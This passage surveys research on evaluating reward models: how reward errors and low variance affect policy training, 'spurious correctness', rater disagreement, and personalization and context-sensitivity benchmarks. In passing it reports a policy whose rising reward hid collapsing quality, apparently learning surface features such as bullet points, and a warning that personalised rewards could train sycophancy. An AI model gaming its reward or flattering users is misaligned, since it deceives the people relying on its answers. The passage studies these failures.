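| An answer that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Benign for a limited time |
| A mediocre answer that the policy writes more often than the best one gets a low score | Can be beneficial |

The classification follows from the rule for updating logits. An answer that scores below the policy's average loses probability, so it hardly matters whether its score is slightly or far too low. The error does matter if the answer is excellent, because the policy then becomes less likely to produce it. An answer's effect is also proportional to its probability, so errors on rare answers matter little at first.

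How rare an answer must be for a reward error on it to be harmless depends on the length of training. In the proof by Shang and colleagues, the maximum allowed probability of such an answer shrinks exponentially with training time. This condition is only sufficient, so errors on more common answers may also be harmless. But it shows how an error that is harmless in a short run can cause over-optimisation in a longer one.

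### How a mediocre answer can stall training

The beneficial errors are the most surprising part of the classification. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for a bad one. The table compares training on these rewards with training on a reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1:

| Answer | Starting probability | Change in logit, true rewards | Change in logit, mediocre answer scored −1 |
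| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | 0.02 | +0.007 | +0.039 |
| Mediocre | 0.90 | +0.126 | −0.036 |
| Bad | 0.08 | −0.133 | −0.003 |

With the true rewards, training can stall as follows:

1. The policy's average reward is 0.66, so the best and the mediocre answer both score above average and both logits rise.
2. The mediocre answer is 45 times as common, so its logit rises about 18 times as fast, although its reward is lower.
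3. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so the best answer becomes even rarer.
4. Once the policy writes almost nothing but the mediocre answer, all its samples get nearly the same reward. The gradient is then tiny, and escaping takes a long time.

With the wrong score, the average is −0.96 and only the best answer is above it. Its probability rises from the start.

Shang and colleagues proved that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. If its starting probability is $p$, training on the true reward takes time at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$, compared with at most on the order of $p^{-1}$ when the mediocre answer scores low. The difference between these times grows without limit as $p$ shrinks, but even the shorter time is then very long, and the ratio grows only as $p^{-1/13}$. For a one-in-a-million answer, the ratio is about 3, ignoring constant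 factors.

The example also shows a limit of reward variance as a measure. At the start, the variance is 0.24 with the true rewards and only 0.08 with the wrong score, yet the wrong score leads to the best answer sooner. Shang and colleagues explain that the variance under the true reward collapses later, when the policy has settled on the mediocre answer, so a measurement before training would miss the collapse.

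The theorem assumes a single prompt and answers that have nothing in common. If the network represents the best and the mediocre answer similarly, learning one can help it learn the other, and giving the mediocre answer a low score may do harm. If the two representations point in opposing directions, the policy may never reach the best answer. A draft with one wrong step probably has much in common with the correct solution, so developers can't simply give low scores to everything mediocre.

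Shang and colleagues found a similar effect with rewards computed by a program. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two constraints, such as starting the answer with a verb. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each satisfied constraint, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When the constraints were equally easy, both versions tended to work. In some exceptions, the policy learned both constraints with partial credit but failed with the all-or-nothing reward, as one would expect if it almost never satisfied both by chance.

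### Harm-aware accuracy

A benchmark can't fully apply this classification, because it knows which answer is better but not the true reward of either. Shang and colleagues therefore made one small change to ranking accuracy. Their harm-aware accuracy over $n$ test items is

$$\text{HAcc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\Big[\max_k r(x_i, y^-_{i,k}) < \max\big\{r(x_i, y^+_i),\ \bar r(x_i)\big\}\Big],$$

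where $y^+_i$ is the chosen answer, the $y^-_{i,k}$ are the rejected ones, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The average $\bar r(x_i)$ comes from sampling the policy's own answers.

Suppose the chosen answer scores 0.3 and a single rejected one scores 0.5. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error. If the policy's own answers average 0.7, harm-aware accuracy counts the item as correct, because training would still move the policy away from the rejected answer. If they average 0.4, harm-aware accuracy also counts the item as an error.

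The formula would give 100% to a reward model that scored the policy's own answers very highly, however badly it ranked the test answers. Reward models tend to give higher scores to text from models in their own family, so one that shares a family with the policy might do better on the formula without training a better policy.

To test the measure, Shang and colleagues used RLOO to train four language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, each with one to three billion parameters. They trained each model with 13 different reward models and averaged three runs for each combination. ArmoRM again provided the ground truth. They then checked how well each version of accuracy predicted the order of the 13 results.

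Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the order better than ordinary accuracy. It also reduced regret, the share of the best available gain that a developer loses by picking the reward model with the highest accuracy. If the best reward model raises the true reward by 0.5 and the chosen one by 0.4, the regret is 20%. But the correlations remained below 0.4, and some were negative. With only 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 could arise by chance even if there were no relationship. Giving less weight to answers that the policy was unlikely to write brought no consistent benefit.

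Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the results much less well than accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set. Like the Pythia results, this suggests that a developer should test a reward model on the prompts that will be used to train the policy, even if that means collecting new labels.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

Low variance can explain a policy that hardly improves. It doesn't explain one that gets worse while its reward rises, as happened in an experiment by Lai and colleagues. They chose two generative reward models with nearly equal accuracy on three sets of answer pairs, including their pairwise version of RewardBench 2:

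| | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2, pairs | PPE, human preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B, accuracy (%) | 74.1 | 87.9 | 65.2 |
| RRM-32B, accuracy (%) | 74.7 | 88.5 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, spurious correctness (%) | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| RRM-32B, spurious correctness (%) | 59.0 | 36.7 | 62.4 |

The team trained two copies of Qwen3-8B with PPO, one using Qwen3-14B as the reward model and the other using RRM-32B. The reward model compared the policy's answer with another model's answer, and the policy earned +1 if its answer won and −1 if its answer lost or was far too long. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on a range of benchmarks, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

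Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to spurious correctness, the share of a reward model's correct verdicts that rest on the wrong reason. In their example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly, and the reward model correctly picks a sympathetic answer over a clinical one, but its explanation is that the answer's bullet points are easy to scan. The verdict still counts as correct when ranking accuracy is measured. A policy trained on many such verdicts could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

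Measuring spurious correctness required a reference reason for each pair. Gemini 3 Pro wrote these, either from the correct label alone or, for HelpSteer3, by combining human annotators' comments. It also judged whether each reward model's reason matched the reference, so it could have penalised sound reasons that differed from its own, and it did have the lowest spurious correctness on RewardBench 2, at 1.7%. However, GPT-5 in thinking mode scored 3.4%, lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4.8%, so the measure doesn't simply favour Google's models.

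Human annotators checked only 53 of the judgements, all on Qwen3-14B's reasons for HelpSteer3 pairs. Gemini agreed closely with them, with an F1 score of 0.90 out of 1. This check doesn't cover the reference reasons that Gemini generated from a label, which make up the other two sets. A written reason may also differ from what produced the verdict.

The two reward models are similar in accuracy but differ in size and training. Qwen3-14B also comes from the same family as the policy, which could have helped it for the same unknown reason that lineage mattered in the RewardBench 2 experiments. In a second, better controlled comparison, Lai and colleagues trained two reward models from Qwen3-8B on the same data. One earned a reward for every correct verdict. The other, trained with their R-Align method, earned it only if a separate language model, GPT-OSS-120B, also judged that the reason given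 for the verdict matched the reference.

The two reward models differed by at most 0.6 points in accuracy on all three sets, but R-Align reduced spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 from 44.6% to 34.6%. The policy trained with the R-Align version averaged 59.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 57.6 for the other. It scored 5.9 points higher on AIME 2025 but 3.4 points lower on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions. Training Qwen3-8B on verdicts alone raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7 to 89.2, yet Qwen3-8B without this training produced a slightly better policy as the reward model (58.1 compared with 57.6).

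Lai and colleagues also propose a fidelity score, the share of all items with both a correct verdict and a matching reason. Fidelity on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.92 with the average scores of the trained policies, compared with 0.38 for accuracy. Much of this gap comes from RRM-32B, which had good accuracy but trained the policy that collapsed. Without it, the correlations calculated from the published scores of the other six reward models are about 0.81 for fidelity and 0.66 for accuracy. Fidelity still correlates more strongly, but six policies are too few to establish that the difference is real.

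### From possible causes to actual ones

The theorems prove that no benchmark that uses only rankings, or ignores the policy, can be guaranteed to identify the reward model that trains the better policy. The proofs use reward models constructed for the argument, so experiments are needed to find out how often reward models trained on real preferences are nearly flat, or wrong about mediocre answers in ways that help training.

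The matched experiments show that such effects can occur in ordinary training, though with fairly small policies. The studies of variance and error types used policies with at most about three billion parameters and mostly measured their success with another reward model. The R-Align experiments used a larger policy, Qwen3-8B, but Lai and colleagues changed only the reasons and didn't report reward variance. An experiment that varied accuracy, variance and the quality of the reasons separately could show which matters most, and whether the answer changes in longer runs.

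Reward variance could also help explain the lineage effect. If the reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave the Tülu policy's answers unusually similar scores, slow learning might account for the policy's poor results. Checking this would require a few thousand sampled answers and no further training. A developer can run the same check on any candidate reward model and treat low variance as a warning, though RM-Gemma-2B shows that high variance is not enough reason to choose a model.

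## Rater surveys and user-specific tests: judging for one person

The research on reward variance and error types used a single "true" reward for each answer, and most reward-model benchmarks mark one answer as the best for everybody. But people who compare answers often disagree, and a reward model that has no information about the person asking can match the preferences of only some of them.

### How often raters disagree

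*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) pairs ratings of language models' answers with detailed information about the raters. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a language model. The researchers then asked each participant to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

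In the survey, most participants agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with mean importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were divided on whether it should reflect their own values, with a mean of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

No model was the first choice of a majority. In the US sample, the most popular model would win 45% of the time against three others picked at random, compared with 25% by chance. This figure reflects more than differences in taste, because participants wrote their own prompts and saw only one answer from each model, so a model could lose because of an unusually poor answer. Kirk and colleagues therefore also looked at people who had asked nearly the same thing, such as the seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists. People's ratings still differed within such groups.

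Model rankings also changed with the raters. Mistral-7B rose seven places when only participants in Africa were counted, and Llama-7B fell seven places when only those in Asia were. Some of these shifts may be chance, because rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied a lot. In a simulation, Kirk and colleagues let 100 white Americans choose a model for everybody and compared it with the choice of a representative sample of 100 Americans. The white group's choice had an average rating across the population that was at least as good, but it left non-white participants worse off, which the average alone would hide.

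All participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, and the sample still leans towards white, Western and educated people. The real range of preferences is probably wider.

In PRISM, two people rarely rate the same pair of answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people rated each pair. MultiPref has four annotators for each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of about 12,000. They counted annotators as divided on a pair if they favoured different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. Annotators were divided on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

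The team then read a sample of the divided pairs and worked out ten causes of disagreement. These were the most common, and one pair can have several:

| Cause | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the answer | 38 | 44 |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20 | 32 |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20 | 22 |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14 | 22 |
| Errors in an answer | 14 | 24 |
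| Two different ways of refusing | 20 | 0 |

When annotators disagree, there is a clear right answer only if the disagreement comes from an error. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste, whereas developers usually treat it as noise and train on the majority label. Identifying the cause of a disagreement also takes judgement, and three of the researchers agreed only moderately when they independently labelled the causes in new examples. Asking the same annotators again a month later would show more directly how much of the disagreement is stable.

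The scores of reward models trained in the usual way hardly reflect these divisions. Zhang and colleagues trained one on aggregated HelpSteer2 ratings. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most called it a tie, 1.22 when they were divided, and 1.34 when they strongly favoured opposite answers. Training a policy on such scores would push it towards one side of a dispute nearly as strongly as towards an answer everyone prefers.

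To address this, the team trained a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. It was clearly better at separating pairs that divided raters from pairs they agreed on. This helps a developer who wants to know when people disagree, but the model can't identify which answer a particular person would choose.

### The ceiling for a reward model that ignores the user

A reward model that sees only the prompt and the answers has to give everyone the same verdict, so if 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, it can match at most 60% of them. Choosing at random doesn't help. If the model picks A with probability $q$ and a share $p$ of people prefer A, its expected accuracy is

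$$q\,p + (1-q)(1-p),$$

which is a straight line in $q$ and so is highest at one of its ends. The best possible accuracy over a whole test set is therefore

$$\text{ceiling} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(p,\ 1-p)\big],$$

the average share of people on the majority side. With equal numbers of 60/40 and 90/10 pairs, it is (0.60 + 0.90)/2 = 75%. No amount of training data or reasoning can raise a user-blind model above that.

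A reward model that captured each user's taste perfectly could score 100% on the same votes only if people never voted against their own taste. If they did so 10% of the time, through haste or a slip, its score would drop to 90%. The user-blind ceiling would also drop, from 75% to 70%, because the 60/40 pairs would produce votes of 58/42 and the 90/10 pairs 82/18. The maximum gain from user information would therefore fall from 25 points to 20.

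Small panels make the ceiling look higher than it is. If people are split evenly on a pair and four of them vote, the majority side gets 69% of the votes on average, although the true ceiling for that pair is 50%. The ceiling can't be estimated from datasets with only one vote per pair, such as PPE's human-preference set, because nobody knows how others would have voted.

The prompt can also reveal something about its author. A question full of statistical jargon probably comes from someone who wants a technical answer. The relevant $p$ is then the share among people who would write that prompt, which may be far from 50%. A reward model can use such clues without a user profile (separate information about the person, such as past questions or votes). To test whether the model uses the profile, an evaluator has to run it with and without one. Swapping in a stranger's profile is a stricter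 check, because any gain that remains can't come from knowing the user.

### Predicting real users' votes

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, built a benchmark called PersonalRewardBench from votes by identifiable, though anonymous, users of Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They removed most of the data in three steps:

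| After this step | Chatbot Arena pairs (users) | PRISM pairs (users) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original data | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| Keep users with at least five pairs | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Keep questions open to personal taste | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Drop pairs on which five language models agree | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

In the second step, GPT-4o-mini used the team's criteria to select questions where two reasonable people could disagree about the better answer, which excludes requests such as sorting a list of numbers. After tuning, the filter matched the team's labels 83% of the time, so some unsuitable questions will have remained. In the third step, five language models judged each pair of answers in both orders. Unanimous verdicts suggested either that one answer was obviously bad or that the user had clicked the wrong one.

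For each test user, the first 70% of conversations serve as history and the last 30% as the test. The median Chatbot Arena user has seven pairs, so a method typically gets about five earlier votes and has to predict two later ones.

SynthesizeMe, the team's own method, turns the earlier votes into a prompt for a language model that acts as a judge:

1. A language model guesses which answer the user preferred and why. The software keeps the explanations that led to correct guesses, and repeats this ten times with different votes to find the set that best predicts some held-back votes.
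2. From these explanations, the model writes a short description of the user, or persona.
3. With the persona in view, the software selects the past votes that are most useful as examples.

These are the results with Llama 3.3 70B:

| Method | Uses the individual's data? | Chatbot Arena (%) | PRISM (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge | No | 56.7 | 54.4 |
| Judge with demographic details | Yes | – | 53.9 |
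| Judge with SynthesizeMe persona only | Yes | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| Judge with SynthesizeMe examples only | Yes | 62.0 | 57.8 |
| Scalar reward model trained on these sites' votes | No | 71.5 | 63.5 |
| The same, with SynthesizeMe personas | Yes | 72.2 | 64.0 |

Past votes helped the judge more than age, gender or nationality did. The gain seems to have come from the examples, since the judge did slightly worse with personas alone than with no information. The personas also only loosely resembled the people they described. PRISM participants had stated what they wanted from a language model, and GPT-4o-mini matched the 70B model's personas to the right person's statement 56% of the time and to a random person's statement 46–47% of the time.

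In the fifth row, an ordinary reward model, trained on many people's votes and told nothing about the current user, beat every personalised judge by a wide margin. Adding personas improved its score by at most 0.7 points, well within the margin of error, so Ryan and colleagues recommend SynthesizeMe mainly for judges without such training. Even on questions selected for personal taste, the shared taste of a site's users predicted a person's choices better than about five of that person's own votes did. A judge that knows nothing about the user can probably score at least 70% on the Chatbot Arena part.

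However, the third filtering step exaggerates the gap between judges and trained reward models. It removed pairs on which five models, including Llama 3.3 70B, gave a unanimous verdict. This eliminated the easy pairs on which such judges do well, while the scalar reward model had no part in the selection.

Judges might predict a user's preferences better with more history from that user. On Chatbot Arena, each additional vote raised the accuracy of the SynthesizeMe judge by about 0.8 points, in a test with 2 to 15 votes per user. Accuracy did not rise similarly on PRISM, where extra votes often come from the same conversation and add little about the person. Commercial assistants have hundreds of conversations with some users, and Ryan and colleagues point out that no public dataset covers this case.

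High accuracy on personal votes could also be undesirable. Some people vote for answers that flatter them or confirm a mistaken belief, and a reward model that predicted those votes perfectly would train a policy to give such answers. Ryan and colleagues warn that personalisation could worsen this tendency, known as sycophancy.

### Recognising a person's style

*PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) narrows the task to writing style. Its generative reward model reads one text by a person and scores how closely two other texts resemble it. The seven-billion-parameter version scored 93.8% on news articles and 94.6% on emails and essays, while the Qwen model it started from scored 77.6% and 75.8%. It also scored 92.3% on kinds of text it wasn't trained on, such as blogs and chat logs. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct did about as well without special training.

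The main test has 334 pairs but only five authors, so it can't show much about how accuracy varies from person to person. Some pairs are probably easy, because under the team's procedure for making pairs, a matching text can be the sample itself with up to six words replaced by synonyms, and a non-matching one can be loosely related text from a language model. The test also measures resemblance to the user's own writing, but someone who writes long, winding emails may still want short answers from an assistant.

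### Answers written for and against one user's needs

Votes are noisy and rarely come with a reason. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by constructing answers to fit a known list of needs. It draws on LaMP-QA, a question-answering benchmark that supplies each user's earlier posts and a rubric of points the user wants the answer to cover. Personalized RewardBench has 2,830 questions, one per user, about arts and entertainment (767), lifestyle and personal development (989), and society and culture (1,074).

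Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers to each question, in at most 100 words each. For the chosen answer, it received the question, the ten most relevant earlier posts and the rubric, which averages about five points. For the rejected answer, it received the same material, but with the rubric points presented as things the user did not expect and with instructions to avoid them. Five annotators rated every answer, and Gemini rewrote the ones they found unsatisfactory.

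In the team's example, a doctoral student asks, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" The rubric includes communication with the supervisor and the effect on productivity. The chosen answer recommends talking openly with the supervisor and proposing a new direction. The rejected answer suggests shifting the research towards newer interests but doesn't address whether to tell the supervisor.

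Ma and colleagues report that the best reward model peaks at 75.94%. That is Gemini 3 Flash's score on lifestyle questions alone, and over all 2,830 questions its accuracy is about 74.8%. Here it is with some of the others:

| Reward model | Arts (%) | Lifestyle (%) | Society (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3 | 70.7 | 73.6 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 66.0 | 71.7 | 75.0 |
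| GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 70.9 | 66.8 |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 48.5 | 59.0 | 55.8 |

None of these reward models received the user's profile, so their scores can't support the team's conclusion that current reward models struggle with personalisation. If half of the pairs depended on facts about the user that the question doesn't contain, even a flawless reward model might score only about 75%, because it would have to guess on those pairs and would get about half of them right.

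Ma and colleagues reply that ordinary reward models have never learned to read profiles, so leaving profiles out gives every model the same conditions. They attribute the above-chance scores to an overlap between personal needs and general good sense, as in the student's question, where almost anyone would prefer the answer that mentions the supervisor. They treat the rest as truly personal, and note that Gemini 3 Flash scores between 97.8% and 99.1% when given the rubric.

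That last result shows that the answers follow the rubric they came from, but not that anyone could work out the rubric from ten old posts. The highest score attainable with a profile may therefore be far below 98%.

### What a profile adds

The team tested reward models with profiles by pasting the user's earlier posts into the prompt. This lowered accuracy, probably because the posts concern other questions and reward models have seldom received such input. The team then trained a separate language model, the planner, to read the question and the posts and predict the rubric. Reward models given the predicted rubric regained the lost accuracy and often did better than with no profile. Apparently, the user's history had to be turned into requirements for the current question before the reward models could use it.

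The evidence from reward models trained for personalisation is mixed. The team trained five kinds on Chatbot Arena votes, each with two sizes of Llama, and evaluated them with and without profiles. Profiles raised accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject with the 8B model, but in only 5 of 15 with the 3B model. The best result in every subject came from a 3B reward model evaluated without profiles.

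According to the team's implementation notes, the "without profile" versions of two methods, including the one with the best results, still received some context about the user and lacked only a written persona. For those two methods, the experiment therefore tests how much a written persona adds to other user information.

### Are the rejected answers otherwise as good?

A test of personal preference needs two answers that would be equally good for a stranger. Ma and colleagues claim that theirs differ only in how well they serve the user. Their annotators' mean ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, don't quite bear this out:

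| Criterion | Chosen answers, range over the three subjects | Rejected answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factuality | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Personal rubric | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

The rubric gap is by far the largest, but the rejected answers also score lower on every general criterion. On arts questions, they average 4.39 for helpfulness, against 4.89 for the chosen answers. Even when the means differ only slightly, helpfulness scores can identify the chosen answer in many pairs. On society questions, nearly all chosen answers must have scored 5 for helpfulness, while the rejected ones averaged 4.30. If 70% of the rejected answers scored 4 and the rest 5, a judge that picked the more helpful answer and guessed on ties would be right about 85% of the time. If a few very bad answers pulled the mean down instead,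 the figure could be as low as 59%. Either way, general quality could account for much of the accuracy that reward models achieve without a profile.

Part of the gap may arise because annotators rated helpfulness and the personal rubric together, and an answer that ignores what the user needs is less helpful to that user. The ratings would be more convincing if they came from annotators who had seen only the question.

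Ma and colleagues also checked whether chosen answers could be identified by style alone. A simple classifier using only the frequencies of words such as "the" and "of" identified them with up to 65% accuracy, and one using features such as sentence length and punctuation did about the same. The team considers this too low for a useful shortcut, though it is clearly better than guessing. In a stronger check, they had Qwen2.5 32B reword every answer. The accuracy of six scalar reward models changed by at most 2.1 points, so the models weren't relying on particular phrases. However, rewording keeps the content, so it would preserve any difference in helpfulness.

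In the same check, an 8B reward model from Skywork averages 62.0% on the original answers, compared with 68.5% in the main results. That difference is about twice the margin of error the team gives for a single subject, so the results may not be repeatable.

### Six reward models and two rankings

Ma and colleagues argue that their benchmark predicts results in use better than PersonalRewardBench does. They took six scalar reward models and used each one to select among 16 answers from a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and to train that policy with PPO. A larger Qwen model then graded the answers against the users' rubrics. The first column below averages the three subjects:

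| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy (%) | Best-of-16 | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9 | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2 8B | 68.5 | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2 1B | 66.9 | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2 3B | 66.8 | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9 | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4 | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The benchmark's Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, is 0.26 with best-of-16 and 0.37 with PPO. With six models, two unrelated rankings would reach 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The correlations for the two parts of PersonalRewardBench are between 0.03 and 0.14, but six models are also too few to show that 0.37 is better than 0.14.

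The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy ranked second in both uses. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90, so whether the benchmark looks weak or excellent depends on this one model.

The team also reports NDCG, a measure that gives most weight to the top of a ranking. Personalized RewardBench scores 0.92 for best-of-16, compared with 0.66 and 0.70 for the two parts of PersonalRewardBench. By the team's formula, a random order of six models would average about 0.70. Most of the advantage comes from ranking InternLM2-7B first, which would happen by chance one time in six.

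Ma and colleagues answer the objection about sample size by noting that each accuracy is measured on roughly a thousand questions, with a margin of error of about three points. Each model's accuracy is therefore known fairly precisely, but the sample for generalising the correlation to other reward models is only the six models tested. Three of the six score within about one point of each other, so even their order on the benchmark is uncertain.

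A ranking based on the PPO results also depends heavily on which runs happened to fail. The team set the penalty on drift from the starting policy to zero, and some policies seem to have collapsed. With the Skywork 8B reward model, the policy scored 0.361 on lifestyle questions but 0.022 on society questions, where the untrained policy had scored 0.138.

The team defends the automatic grader by showing that the grader preferred the same answer as human annotators on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs. In those pairs, one answer covers the rubric and the other deliberately avoids it. Ranking 16 answers from a small policy, most of which cover little of the rubric, is harder, and the grader may agree with humans much less often there.

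The comparison with PersonalRewardBench also favours the new benchmark by design, because the final grades use its questions and rubrics. That overlap may suit a developer whose users resemble those in LaMP-QA. For other users, the comparison needs to be repeated with more reward models and with grades from the users themselves.

### Raters who stand in for the user

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) describes small reward models trained to predict human ratings of personalised answers. Their predictions had a Spearman correlation of only about 0.3 with the ratings, similar to that of the stronger language models used as judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another, which limits how well any single score can match their ratings.

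As in Personalized RewardBench, these ratings come from people judging on someone else's behalf. The near-perfect agreement in that benchmark is probably due in large part to its explicit rubric and deliberately opposed answers. Without such a rubric, a low correlation could mean that the reward model, the annotators, or both misjudge the user. Only the user can tell which, and even the user may want something different in another situation.

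### User profiles and base models

The usual benchmarks for base models, such as MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, have the same correct answers for everyone and include no user profiles. LaMP and LaMP-QA, which include a user's history, belong to a separate line of research on personalised answers.

A harness task could easily include a user profile. The prompt template could place the user's earlier posts before the question, and the harness could compare the log-likelihoods of the two answers. But a base model would favour the answer more likely to follow those posts, which may just be the one that sounds like them. To test whether the model had inferred the user's needs, an evaluator would have to repeat the test with someone else's posts and check that the preference changed.

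## Tests that change the context

To test how a reward model uses context, an evaluator keeps the prompt and both answers fixed, changes only the stated context, and checks whether the model's preference changes as it should. The context can be a criterion, a situation, a document, a definition of what counts as harmful, or a user's profile, which the evaluator replaces with a stranger's.

### One pair of answers, two correct verdicts

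Suppose someone asks, "What does a p-value of 0.03 mean?" One answer gives the definition in a single sentence. The other takes three paragraphs and explains the idea with coin tosses. A statistician who wants to check the wording needs the short answer, and a student in the first week of a course needs the long one. Two imaginary reward models might score the answers like this:

| Reward model | Stated reader | Short answer | Long answer | Verdict |
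| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the context | Statistician | 1.4 | 1.1 | Right |
| Ignores the context | Student | 1.4 | 1.1 | Wrong |
| Uses the context | Statistician | 1.6 | 0.9 | Right |
| Uses the context | Student | 0.7 | 1.5 | Right |

A reward model that ignores the context gets exactly one of the two cases right, whether it prefers the long answer or the short one. Over a whole set of such pairs it scores 50%, however well it can assess statistics or writing quality. On personal votes, by contrast, a reward model that has no information about the user can do fairly well by predicting the majority's preference.

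A wrong verdict can have three causes. The test may leave out the context, so the reward model lacks information about who is asking. The model may receive the context but not use it. Or it may rely on a misleading cue, for example by favouring any answer that mentions statisticians.

### Pairs made to reverse

When Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, began their work, they found no open preference data in which the context largely determined the right answer. They therefore made their own set, Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), with GPT-4 Turbo:

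1. They took about 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer.
2. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two specific criteria and two good answers, each better under one criterion. The criteria couldn't be direct opposites, such as "short" and "detailed".
3. It then checked its own proposals and rejected those that broke the rules.
4. For each remaining criterion, it wrote a scenario that explained who was asking and why, and filtered the results again.

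In one example, a user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An answer about nutrition and history suits a student on a nutrition course, while one about sales and supply chains suits a student in a business competition. In blind checks of 100 samples, people agreed with the intended preference 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

The table shows accuracy on the 1,000 test items and on Multifaceted Bench, where the context is a system prompt (standing instructions to a model on how to behave). Without context, all these models scored between 49% and 52%.

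| Model | RPR, criterion (%) | RPR, scenario (%) | System prompt (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B, base model | 72.6 | 66.9 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5 | 81.1 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1 | 74.8 | 64.0 |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 86.7 | 74.9 | 67.9 |
| Mistral CARM (7B) | 98.5 | 96.2 | 78.7 |

Instruction tuning helped a great deal (first two rows). Mistral CARM is a version of Mistral RM trained partly on RPR pairs. Its RPR scores may reflect training on GPT-4 Turbo's style, but it also gained almost 11 points on the system prompts, which came from another team.

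If a model ignores the context on a share $s$ of the items and judges the rest perfectly, its expected accuracy is $1 - s/2$. GPT-4 Turbo's 74.8% on scenarios is about what it would score if it ignored the context on half of the items. This score is surprisingly low for the model that wrote the scenarios. The rating method may partly explain it, because GPT-4 Turbo had to rate each answer separately from 1 to 10 without giving reasons, which probably produced many ties.

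The accuracies also don't show how often a model judged a pair correctly in both contexts. A scalar reward model without context would score exactly 50% if the test included both contexts for every pair. UltraRM, another reward model, scored 52.3%, so the team apparently tested only one context per pair.

Pitis and colleagues also give a bound that separates a missing context from an ignored one. Let $\Delta_c$ be how much better the first answer really is in the true context $c$, and $\hat\Delta_c$ the reward model's estimate when it knows $c$. If it has to guess and assumes the context $\hat c$, then

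$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \le |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|.$$

Suppose the short answer about p-values is 2 points better for the statistician. A reward model given the reader's background would score it 1.5 points better, but without that information the model scores it 1 point worse, as it would for a student. Of the 3-point total error, 0.5 comes from inaccurate scoring and 2.5 from scoring for the wrong reader. In this case, finding out who is asking would help more than training a better reward model.

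### Criteria that contradict good taste

A model can score well on RPR when the criterion describes a reasonable taste, and still fall back on its general idea of quality when the criterion is strange. To test this, the team added two odd instructions to ordinary preference pairs. The "nonsense" criterion announced a game in which answers should make no sense and ratings should be random, so accuracy should fall to about 50%. The "negative" criterion asked for high ratings for poor answers, so accuracy should fall far below 50%. These are the results on Preference Bench, a set written by GPT-4:

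| Model | No added criterion (%) | Nonsense (%) | Negative (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prometheus-2 (7B) | 95.0 | 87.6 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 88.3 | 73.8 | 86.5 |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 89.4 | 80.8 | 50.5 |
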